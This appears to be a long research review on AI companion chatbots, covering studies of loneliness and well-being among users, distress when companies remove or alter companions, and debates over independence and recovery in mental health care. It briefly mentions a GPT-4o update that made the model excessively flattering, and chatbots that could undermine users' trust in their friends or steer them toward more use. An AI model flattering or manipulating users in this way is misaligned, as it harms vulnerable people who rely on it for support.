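Critics of companion robots worry that a daughter will visit less often if her mother has a robot to talk to, or that a council will cut its visiting scheme because a robot costs less. Greg Olsen, who directs New York's Office for the Aging, told CBS News that the devices complement human contact, and the agency still provides home visits. He also said that technology lets the agency serve two million more people. Even if both statements are true, each person could still receive less human attention.

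The phone-call trial is slightly reassuring, because participants' social networks did not shrink significantly compared with those of people who had no calls. But the trial used human callers and covered only four weeks, and a family's habits or a council's budget would take much longer than that to change.

This objection supports caution about giving people companions, but it also implies that taking them away is more dangerous. If the daughter has stopped coming on Sundays because of the robot, she may not start again when it goes. Her mother would then have less company than before the robot arrived, and would be worse off even if losing it didn't itself distress her.

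An AI companion could reduce this risk by asking about visitors from the start and noticing when they come less often. It could suggest that she ring her daughter or, with her permission, tell the daughter that she misses the Sunday visits. If her human contact has fallen since the companion arrived, the service should try to restore it before considering gradually reducing its support. If she has nobody left to ring, it should let her decide how often they talk and not schedule an end.

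## Are lonely or chronically distressed people better off after months of chatbot use?

Letting a lonely person keep using a chatbot indefinitely makes sense only if long use doesn't leave her lonelier, and some research suggests it might. In year-long studies, heavier users tend to end up with slightly lower well-being, and experiments lasting a few weeks have found little benefit that builds up over time. These findings are the best evidence against simply continuing support, but they are weaker evidence about isolated old people and people with severe mental illness, because the researchers mostly recruited students and younger or middle-aged adults from the general population.

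### Following users for a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to examine whether using chatbots socially makes people lonelier or whether lonely people turn to chatbots. It found some evidence of both, depending on the measure of loneliness.

On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased later reported more loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

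The single question may have detected a real change in feeling that the broader measure missed, or it may have been noisier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Their second result matters either way, because if loneliness leads people to chatbots, chatbot users will be lonelier than other people even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Each time they asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. People who scored higher on these measures in the first survey tended to score higher in the second, and those who scored higher in the second tended to have lower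 well-being.

The associations were very small. Using chatbots more intensely at the start, by one standard deviation above average, was associated through continued use with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. The difference would be about a twentieth of a point on the survey's question about satisfaction with life. Early use had no other clear association with later well-being.

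Nearly 63 percent of the original participants did not return for the second survey, most of them because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited people. The most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. If the missing heavy users were mostly thriving, the study overestimates the harm, and if they were mostly doing badly, it underestimates it. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but acknowledge that this can't correct for causes of dropout they didn't measure.

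Reverse causation is another problem. Suppose a man's marriage ends five months after the first survey, and he becomes unhappy and starts talking to a chatbot every night. At the second survey he reports heavier use and lower well-being, although the chatbot caused neither the divorce nor his unhappiness. Adjusting for his well-being at the first survey doesn't solve this, because he was fine then.

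By the second survey, 108 of the 439 respondents had stopped using Character.AI. Their results can't show what happens when a service withdraws a companion, because they chose to stop, and people who had used the chatbots less intensively were more likely to stop.

### What Replika users wrote before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts rather than survey responses. They collected posts that users of the companion app Replika wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They then matched these people with similar Reddit users who had posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or neither, and compared how much each group's language had changed.

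The Replika users wrote more about relationships and grief than the comparison groups did. Their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 active users, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary of the research.

This design is better than simply comparing users with non-users, but it works only if the groups were changing in similar ways before the Replika users joined, and they may not have been. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one during a period of loneliness or grief, or after a relationship ended. Someone who downloads Replika the week after a funeral would probably have written more about grief that year even without the app. People who join a forum where others discuss loneliness may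 also write more openly about their own.

Some interviewees had used the chatbot to practise difficult conversations, for example with a supervisor at work, while others described relying on it too much or withdrawing from people. HIIT reports that the researchers do not think their findings settle whether such support helps or harms.

### Does a chatbot take the place of people?

If chatbots make people lonelier, the most likely reason is that they take up time people would otherwise spend with others. In Zhang and colleagues' second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. After accounting for in-person contact, the researchers found no clear direct link between chatbot use and well-being.

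That pattern fits chatbot use displacing in-person contact but doesn't establish it. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's contact had fallen. Users may instead talk to a chatbot because they already see few people.

An experiment can separate these explanations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked ChatGPT and dozens of similar services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by about 0.16 standard deviations, although they could use AI again.

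In about 8 percent of written answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes. In 42 percent, people reported little or no change in their social lives, and in 9 percent they reported worse or mixed results.

Of the studies discussed here, this is the closest to a discontinuation trial, and its results favoured stopping. The benefit was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who spent more time on it each day. Displacement may build up over months and years, or early adopters may differ from other people, since they chose when to start.

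However, these users got little emotional support from ChatGPT. About 84 percent used it most often for productivity, and only about 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which would deter people who depended on it. Participants also knew how long they had to stop, and more of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. The researchers found no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

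The benefit also seems to require having someone else to turn to. A woman who can't ask ChatGPT how to unblock her sink may ring her neighbour and end up staying for tea. If she has no neighbour to ring, she simply loses the chatbot's help and conversation. People who see almost nobody have little human contact for a chatbot to displace, so the main argument for withdrawing one is weakest for them. They may still be able to rebuild contact, though, and a chatbot could make them less inclined to try.

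### Experiments that gave people a chatbot

Other experiments have people start using a chatbot, which avoids the problem of lonely people choosing to use one. The most favourable results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to a companion chatbot. Talking to the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, people felt less lonely over a week of using a companion. The researchers concluded that the relief depended especially on whether people felt heard.

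A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia had a less encouraging result. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry each day. They based the chatbot, called Sam, on principles from relationship science, according to their preprint, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Loneliness fell by around 9 percent among students who texted each other and by around 2 percent in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

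Li said the team had expected the chatbot to help about as much as a fellow student, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal gained as much as those who talked to a sympathetic chatbot.

Both results can be right, because a chatbot may make people feel less lonely just after a conversation but not a fortnight later. Texting a stranger may start a friendship, especially between new students at the same university who both need friends. Few isolated people in their eighties have that opportunity, so their choice may be between the chatbot and the journal.

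Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger impact on their relationships with other people. The impact measure combined helpful and harmful effects, so it doesn't show whether these people were better or worse off.

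They also followed up with participants four weeks after the experiment ended. To test whether the chatbot was habit-forming, they checked whether people kept using Replika more than others kept playing the word games. This comparison can't show whether someone who stopped felt worse.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a warmer chatbot benefits people more. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

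At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. The warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, though this benefit shrank with repeated use. At the end of the month, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection).

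People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who had only one conversation. A month later, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed personal matters for four weeks. The daily conversations about politics therefore seemed to help, and those about personal matters seemed to do neither good nor harm. The comparison with the one-conversation group is less reliable, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

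Although people's enjoyment of the warm versions declined, their attachment grew. Over the month, people in all groups became sadder about their conversations ending, with most of the increase in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Sadness increased more steeply with the warm versions. About 23 percent of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers interpret as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimated that for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, one more would show this pattern than if all 11 had discussed politics with a cold one.

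Wanting something more while liking it less is a reasonable warning sign of emotional dependence, but it isn't enough to establish it. Emotional dependence means that the reliance harms the person or crowds out other relationships. The researchers did not find that the warm versions harmed people's health.

If a chatbot can be a treatment that helps only while people use it, it should at least keep working during that time, so relief that fades with continued use would count against this idea. The warm versions' effect on mood did not hold steady even for four weeks. However, most participants had not sought out a companion. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and only 4 percent did so daily. People who keep using a chatbot for a year may be those for whom the relief lasts, or those who find it hardest to stop.

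Fang and colleagues (2025) also ran a randomised study that lasted for weeks, but Guingrich and Graziano point out that it had no control group of people who didn't use a chatbot. The study therefore can't show whether participants would have been better off without one.

The claim that months of chatbot use make people worse off combines these experiments, none of which lasted for months, with year-long studies that can't establish cause because they did not assign anyone to use a chatbot or go without.

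### Companions and therapeutic chatbots

Most of this research concerns companions such as Replika or general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Therapeutic chatbots are instead meant to reduce the symptoms of an illness by a recognised method. Kirk and colleagues note that their experiment imitates general-purpose AI used for emotional support, not AI trained for therapy. Their results do not show that a chatbot built to deliver CBT would fail.

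The success of therapeutic chatbots also does not show that companions work. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) review early research in which users of purpose-built mental health chatbots became less depressed and felt understood. They point out that company employees with a financial interest in the product did all or most of the work in several of those studies, and they argue that the results do not carry over to general-purpose systems, which nobody designed for mental health care. Large language models now feature in nearly half of newly published studies of AI for mental health, but researchers have clinically tested only a small minority of these systems.

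Someone with chronic depression might feel less lonely in the evenings with a companion chatbot but stay just as depressed, or she might become less depressed through a therapeutic program that gives her no company. A trial in people without a diagnosed illness can't show her doctor which kind of tool would help her.

### Who benefits?

In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025), Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, mostly in the United States. Users with longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for personality, social network size and problematic use, such as losing control of their use or feeling bad when they couldn't chat. The researchers also sorted the users into seven types.

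| Type of user | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light | 15% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Average to low | Low |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Very low | Average |

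The "fulfilled dependent" users had the longest sessions and were among the highest scorers for problematic use, yet they were less lonely than average and said chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. The "lonely moderate" users scored about as high for problematic use but were very lonely and had little social contact. A system that chose whom to taper based only on amount of use would start with the fulfilled dependent group.

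But a single survey can't show that chatbots made the fulfilled users fulfilled. They may already have had enough friends and also enjoyed talking to a chatbot. The types also overlap. Liu and colleagues calculated a standard score for how well people fit their own group, which runs from -1 to 1, and got -0.04, so close to zero that many people would fit another group about as well. A service should therefore not use these types to classify individual users.

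People's stated reasons for using a chatbot also don't reliably show whether they have come to rely on it. In Liu and colleagues' study, only about 12 percent of the reasons participants gave for starting concerned companionship. Curiosity was much more common, but people who cite curiosity may still have come to rely on the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes an earlier study in which just under 12 percent of users named companionship as their main motive, but the motives people gave did not match their chat transcripts and their own descriptions of the chatbots.

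### When other support is missing

Vecchione and colleagues studied 18 people in the United States who were already using general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over six months they interviewed all 18, and eight also kept a diary for four weeks. Many had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get or afford other help. One participant couldn't pay $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate that the online therapy company BetterHelp had offered. Others had lost their therapist and their friends at the same time when they moved for work or study.

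Some participants had people they could talk to but didn't want to burden them, and others had nobody. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through." For most of the group, the chatbot filled gaps in their support, such as the hours when a therapist wasn't available, rather than replacing a person.

The participants recruited by Vecchione and colleagues valued chatbots for their low cost, quick replies and lack of judgment. They also described becoming dependent on them and hearing only their own side of an argument confirmed, and some kept using them despite knowing the risks. The researchers suggest that what looks like overreliance may reflect a lack of other support, which is a fair reason not to conclude that someone has a problem from their message count alone. But they recruited people who had chosen to keep using chatbots, so the study missed those who had tried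 one, found it useless or harmful, and quit.

For lonely or chronically distressed people, "better off" has to mean better off than they would be with the other support they could actually get. Li's students did better with a human correspondent, which is a reason to find an isolated person a correspondent, but not to take away his chatbot if he can't have one. The journaling result is harder to dismiss, because anyone can keep a journal. If a chatbot helps no more than writing a sentence a day, an isolated person would lose little when it stopped. It is unknown whether that holds for people with nobody else, since the students had just arrived at a university where they could make many friends.

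The poor average results don't show whether isolated people are an exception. If the well-being of 100 users falls by an average of 0.4 points over a year, each may have lost 0.4 points, or 80 may have lost one point while 20 gained two. In the second case, withdrawing the chatbot from everyone would take a benefit away from those 20. Anyone who claims that isolated users are among the 20 needs evidence from a study that includes enough of them and compares those who keep a chatbot with similar people who don't.

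None of the studies described here randomly stopped support for people who had come to rely on it. When a company closes or changes a companion app, such people do lose support, but the change affects all users at once and leaves no comparison group. Zhao and colleagues have shown that researchers can block AI services for two weeks and track how people's social lives change. A similar trial could recruit people who use a chatbot for support and see few others, and assign them to keep it, taper off it, or taper while a volunteer starts to call. It would need to last for months and let anyone who got worse have the chatbot back. If the people with volunteers did well and those who only tapered did badly, the trial would show that the chatbot had been substituting for human company, and that removing it is safe only once people have that company.

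## Who is harmed when an AI companion is taken away?

Companies sometimes take an AI companion away from all its users at once by closing the app, replacing the language model behind it, or forbidding a kind of conversation that people valued. Many users have written about these losses online as they happened, and their posts are among the best evidence available on who suffers and why.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 disruptions to AI companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, users lost a whole service, a character or a model. In most of the others, the companion remained, but it behaved differently, or the company limited what users could do with it or how much they could talk to it. Companies acted for safety or legal reasons in half the cases. Most of the rest were business decisions, such as closing after funding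 fell through.

### Distress on Reddit after 19 disruptions

Nineteen of the disruptions had a clear start date and active enough Reddit forums to analyse. Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million posts and comments from these forums, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after it. They used software to label each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list to score how intense and how positive the language of grief was.

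The researchers analysed the daily results with an interrupted time-series model, which uses the trend before an event to estimate what would have happened without it. In simplified form:

*distress on a given day = baseline + earlier trend + background changes + jump + (change in trend × days since the disruption)*

The jump and the change in trend apply only once the disruption begins. The estimate of background changes came from forums that the disruptions did not directly affect, which covered films, mental health and the voice assistant Alexa.

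Immediately after an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 percent, stress by about 6 percent, and suicidal thoughts by about 12 percent. The language of grief also became more intense. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average rise. These changes are modest. If 20 posts in every 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, about 22 would have done so afterwards. The figure for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1 percent fall to a 25 percent rise.

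The share of distressed posts can also rise without anyone's mental health getting worse, because a disruption gives upset users a new reason to post. The software may have misclassified some mourning as suicidal thoughts, since many users describe losing a companion as a death. Unless users had lost access completely, Do and colleagues counted a disruption only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, so their sample leaves out changes that nobody minded.

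### What made some disruptions worse

Do and colleagues rated each disruption as high or low on four risk dimensions, using only facts a company could know before making the change.

| Risk dimension | What earns a high rating | Rated high, of 30 | Link with distress in posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | The change removes or sharply restricts something that users relied on for the relationship | 22 | Larger immediate rises in suicidal expression, loneliness, depression and stress |
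| Population vulnerability | The change directly affects a group known to be vulnerable, such as children or people with mental illness | 9 | No clear link |
| Communication deficit | The company gives too little information beforehand | 20 | Depression grew over the following days |
| Transition-support deficit | The company offers no practical help, such as a way to save conversations or keep using the old model | 22 | Larger immediate rises in loneliness and depression |

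Relational discontinuity, or how much a disruption breaks the user's relationship with the companion, mattered most consistently. Disruptions rated high on it raised the odds of suicidal expression by 46 percent compared with those rated low (plausible range 10 to 91 percent). The rating does not depend on the size of the technical change. Users lost part of the relationship when a company banned romantic conversation, even though they could still open the app. When two companion apps disappeared from iPhones, by contrast, the same companions were still available another way.

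Two changes to GPT-4o, a model that some ChatGPT users treated as a friend, show the same distinction. In April 2025 an update made it excessively flattering, a change Do and colleagues rated low because the model remained available. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o, a change they rated high. They cite Lai's analysis of the resulting #Keep4o protest, which found that users objected partly because they had relied on GPT-4o as a tool and partly because they saw it as an irreplaceable companion.

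The odds of loneliness were 49 percent higher when companies offered no practical help during a disruption than when they did. However, companies that offer help, such as letting users save their conversations, may also handle the change more carefully in other ways, and 19 disruptions are too few to separate these influences reliably.

### Were vulnerable users hit harder?

Distress did not clearly rise more when a change affected a vulnerable group, but the study could easily have missed a real difference. Only nine of the 30 disruptions were rated high for population vulnerability, and the analysis left out 11 of the 30. Several of the nine involved specialised products, such as the mental health chatbots Woebot and Yara, and Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten. Products like these may not have had forums busy enough to study.

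The method also measured whole forums rather than individual users. When Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats, adults could still post in the same forums, and their posts may have hidden a strong reaction among teenagers.

The main problem for isolated adults is the definition of vulnerability. Do and colleagues counted a group as vulnerable only if its age, health or stage of development made its vulnerability clear beforehand. They recognise that any companion's users may include people who are lonely, distressed or highly dependent on it. But nobody can usually identify all of these people in advance, and judging vulnerability by how upset users became would have been circular. A shutdown that cut off thousands of housebound widowers would therefore rate low if the app was meant for the general public.

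The study therefore can't show whether people with recurrent depression, people in crisis or isolated older people suffer more than other users. Based on other research, Do and colleagues still recommend extra preparation for vulnerable groups.

### Did the distress last?

After its initial rise, stress fell by about 0.4 percent a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the average rise would disappear in about 15 days, just after the study period ended. Anxiety, depression and stress also declined faster after disruptions that damaged the relationship than after those that left it intact.

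The study found no clear decline in suicidal expression within the two weeks, however. Expressions of grief kept intensifying where companies had offered no practical help, and depression increased by about 1.4 percent a day where they had communicated badly. Even a decline is hard to interpret, because the unhappiest users may have recovered, moved to another app or stopped posting.

### Attachment and grief

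When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 with about a week's notice, Banks collected written accounts from 58 users. According to Do and colleagues, most experienced the closure as a complex emotional and technological event. They often described it as a death, literally or metaphorically, and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied an update that changed users' AI companions without removing them. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. Users had no warning, and companions that had flirted with them the day before now asked to change the subject. The following month, the company let existing users go back to the earlier version.

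In Replika's Reddit forums, the share of posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" rose from 0.13 percent before the change to 0.65 percent afterwards, which was still only 63 of 9,721 posts. Negative posts remained unusually common for nearly a month. Posting also increased from 93 to 374 posts a day, so the mix of users may have changed.

De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed Replika users. A group of 101 felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. Those in a romantic relationship with their companion, or with a lifetime subscription, tended to feel closest. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses, from 0 to 100. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The researchers recruited these users through Replika forums, so the sample was probably more devoted than most users.

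In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold and rejecting them rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. When the company also let users return to the old version, the average for those with a cold companion was 39. In a further study, losing the companion's familiar identity led to more mourning among people who had invested more in a subscription. These experiments measured what people expected to feel, which may differ from what they would feel after a real loss.

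*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) draws on about 800 posts from five forums about AI companions and chatbots. People who gave their companion a name and described it as a partner or relative tended to express intense grief, while people who described it as a tool mostly complained about poor service. Those who thought they could still recover the companion often tried repeatedly to do so. One user kept feeding old conversations into new chatbots and called this a "cyclical sequence of pain".

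People seem to grieve for an AI companion even when they have human company. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a man who had a wife and children he loved, yet felt "empty" after uninstalling a role-playing app. An older woman who speaks to nobody else might grieve less than he did but lose far more of her daily contact. A service that used grief to decide who needed the companion most could choose the wrong person.

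### The removals in China

In July 2026, several large Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, closed or restricted companions that users had created, as new national rules on humanlike AI took effect (Fu, 2026, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*). Companies differed in how much notice they gave and whether users could save their conversations.

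Li Linlin, 24, told Fu that she had cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. She never got to say goodbye. Song Wenxin, 22, was less attached to AI, but said it had helped her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Both accounts are plausible but anecdotal. Fortune published the same report as *‘I still miss him’*, with a headline claiming that "millions" were bereft. The article doesn't include figures for how many people lost a companion or were distressed.

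*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on RedNote, a Chinese social media app. Some users said they had turned to AI because they had no other emotional support, and that removing it left them with even less. One user who moved a companion to another service felt as if they had lost their lover a second time, while another found that conversation there still came naturally. When someone suggested rebuilding a companion on a home computer, a user replied that they didn't have a computer.

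Other users said goodbye and accepted the ending. Some helped strangers save their conversations, and some set up a support group. Some people therefore met others who understood the loss, though only those able to find and use such a community could benefit.

Yuan and colleagues did not try to estimate how common any of these reactions were. RedNote's users are mostly young and urban, so the sample probably includes almost no isolated older people. The researchers selected 34 posts written after the shutdown, but 14 disappeared before they could collect the full discussions. The missing posts could have come from people who were doing badly or who had moved on.

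### Can these losses tell us about a taper?

These studies suggest that what Kelly and colleagues call discontinuation effects go beyond annoyance at losing a product. Losing a companion can hurt, especially when people are strongly attached to it. But a sudden loss imposed on everyone by a company is very different from a gradual reduction agreed to by the user.

Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI would end. The warning helped most among those who were more attached. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who chose to leave a companion seemed, from their posts, better able to accept the ending. But people usually choose to leave when they feel ready, so their calmer posts don't show that having a choice made the ending easier to accept.

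Of these disruptions, company limits on how much people can talk come closest to a taper. Character.AI first restricted users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then removed it altogether. But this schedule did not depend on whether each teenager was coping. Do and colleagues did not estimate the effect of such limits separately.

Grief is also different from relapse. The trial of dialectical behaviour therapy described earlier found that a shorter course did not lead to meaningfully more self-harm, even though its patients were people who often find endings painful. Someone can relapse without grieving, too. A man with bipolar disorder might not mourn his chatbot, but without its nightly conversation he might gradually start going to bed later and become ill two months after it stopped. A count of sad posts over 14 days would not detect his relapse.

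People's grief for Replika is therefore not a reason to reject planned fading, but we also shouldn't assume that a slow, agreed taper is safe. The experiment with the cold companion suggests that a system that fades by becoming distant and brushing off attempts to talk could feel like a rejection, even if the change is gradual. Spacing out its check-ins while keeping its manner the same might avoid that, but it would still leave some users with nobody to talk to on the days between.

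## Is independence the right goal for everyone?

Users who could cope alone would have lost less when companies removed their companions. That is one good reason to make independence the goal of support. Planned fading makes it the goal for everyone, but some philosophers and many people with long-term mental illness think this is a mistake.

### Why independence is a sensible default

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "self-efficacy" for a person's belief that they can do what a situation demands. He argued that people build this belief mainly by succeeding at hard things themselves. A man who gets through a panic attack alone learns that he can, but if he uses a chatbot every time, he may credit the chatbot and feel no more capable at the tenth attack than at the first.

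Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people do well when they feel competent, connected to others and autonomous. "Autonomous" here means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts as one's own, which does not require independence from other people. A woman who freely chooses to ring her sister before every big decision is acting autonomously, while a man who copes alone because a clinic discharged him against his wishes is not. The theory supports teaching people skills, but it gives no reason to make them manage without anyone.

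Respect is another reason to make independence the default. A helper who assumes that someone can't manage may be wrong, and the person may come to believe it too. The founders of the Madison programme feared that hospitals did this to patients, and Langer and Rodin had a similar worry about nursing homes. The default also means that helpers have to justify carrying on, so people are less likely to keep receiving help for years just because nobody asked whether they still needed it.

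Helpers may also benefit from being needed. A therapist loses income when a client leaves, and a company that sells subscriptions may lose a customer when a lonely user makes friends. This can matter even when helpers act in good faith, because they have no reason to check whether the person still needs them. But a company can also gain by giving less support. It pays for the computing power each conversation uses, so a heavy user on a flat subscription may cost more than she pays. The company could reduce her support to save money and say that it was helping her become independent.

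These arguments justify giving most people a chance to manage with less support. They are much weaker for someone who has tried several times and become ill each time.

### The argument from dependency

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability, argues that dependency is an ordinary part of human life and that a just society has to make room for it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together feminist work on "relational autonomy", the idea that people develop and exercise the ability to direct their own lives through their relationships. Together these ideas support an argument against making independence a universal goal:

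1. Everyone depends on others in childhood, most people do so again in illness or old age, and some do so all their lives.
2. Directing one's own life takes abilities such as knowing what one wants and trusting one's judgement, and other people help to sustain them.
3. Lasting reliance on others can therefore be compatible with self-direction, and some people can't direct their lives without it.
4. So the fact that someone relies on support is not, by itself, a reason to withdraw it.

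The first two steps are hard to deny, and the conclusion is modest. It does not imply that any particular reliance is good. Theorists of relational autonomy also stress that relationships can damage self-direction. For example, a woman whose husband makes every decision for her may stop trusting herself to make decisions.

Kittay is also writing about reliance on people who care for the dependent person and respond to their needs. A chatbot is a company's product, so the argument covers it only if we also assume that the software serves the user's interests well enough to take on part of a carer's role. If that role requires actually caring about someone, the assumption is doubtful at best. A weaker version requires only that the support works and that the user controls it. A wheelchair can meet that requirement without caring about its user, and many disabled people rely on one for life.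 Disability activists have long argued that independence means controlling the help one receives, even if one always needs it.

The weaker version is more promising for chatbots, but a wheelchair meets it more easily. A chatbot can suggest to a user that her friends don't understand her, and the company that makes it can change its personality overnight. To qualify, a chatbot would have to remain available, leave the user in control and not steer her towards using it more. The companion chatbots that companies removed or altered without warning failed at least the first of these conditions.

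Patricia Deegan, a psychologist who was diagnosed with schizophrenia as a teenager, makes a more practical case in her 1988 essay *Recovery*. She argues that rehabilitation programmes too often adopt only the values of competition, individual achievement and self-sufficiency. She calls these values oppressive for some people, especially those who relapse often. For them, "independent living" can mean sitting alone in a rooming house, and job training can mean failing one programme after another until they feel worthless.

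Deegan would offer such people other options alongside the usual programmes, including communal housing and workplaces where colleagues cover for someone during a relapse. She also wants programmes to be "fail-proof", meaning that people can always come back and pick up where they left off. Her evidence is her own experience and that of people she knew. It shows how a plan built on steady progress can harm someone whose illness keeps returning, but not how many people would prefer these arrangements.

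### The dispute over recovery

Deegan called what she was describing recovery, and insisted that it did not mean a cure. The best-known definition, quoted in IMPACT's *Recovery-based approaches to mental health* (2025), is similar. In 1993 William Anthony described recovery as a way of living a satisfying and hopeful life even within the limits of an illness. On this view, a woman who hears voices every day and sees a nurse every week can be in recovery if she is living a life she has chosen.

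*Recovery-oriented psychiatry*, by Speyer, Roe and Slade, traces the idea of recovery to a grassroots movement for social justice. Governments and health services then took it up, and some used it for their own purposes. *Rediscovering Recovery* (2012) notes that the idea helped justify closing residential services. *Reassessing recovery in the light of mad studies* (2026), written from a psychiatric survivor's perspective, criticises governments for linking recovery with pressure on people in distress to take jobs, often poor ones with little support.

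Recovery in the Bin, a British group led by people who have used mental health services, adopted its founding principles in February 2015 (Free Psychotherapy Network, *Recovery In The Bin*, 2015). Asylum published a later version (*Recovery in the Bin*, 2015). The group argues that services have "colonised" recovery and now use it to discipline people. It demands an end to unreasonable pressure to recover, such as being discharged too soon. Some members call themselves "UnRecovered" as a political position, not because they wish to stay ill.

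The group wants to save the original idea's principles of autonomy and self-determination, but says people can achieve them only collectively, because bad housing, poverty and racism keep many of them unwell. In *Uncovering Recovery*, Harper and Speed similarly criticise talk of recovery for turning distress into an individual's problem. Harper told Mad in America that people who find it hard to change may come to blame themselves.

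Some advocates of recovery had already conceded much of this. In *Uses and abuses of recovery*, Slade, Amering and colleagues (2014) list seven ways in which services misuse the idea, including treating recovery as a reason to close services and as a matter of making people independent and normal. In their view, a service that discharges someone too soon in the name of recovery has misunderstood recovery.

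The critics can fairly reply that a correct definition protects nobody if the people who control budgets keep using the wrong one, but manifestos and interviews can't show how often services discharge people too early. Another of the seven misuses that Slade and colleagues list is a clinician's belief that recovery doesn't apply to "my" patients, which is also a warning for anyone who wants to exempt some users from fading. A chatbot that never plans to reduce its support for a man with schizophrenia should still take an interest in the job or the flat he wants.

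### *Jimmo v. Sebelius*

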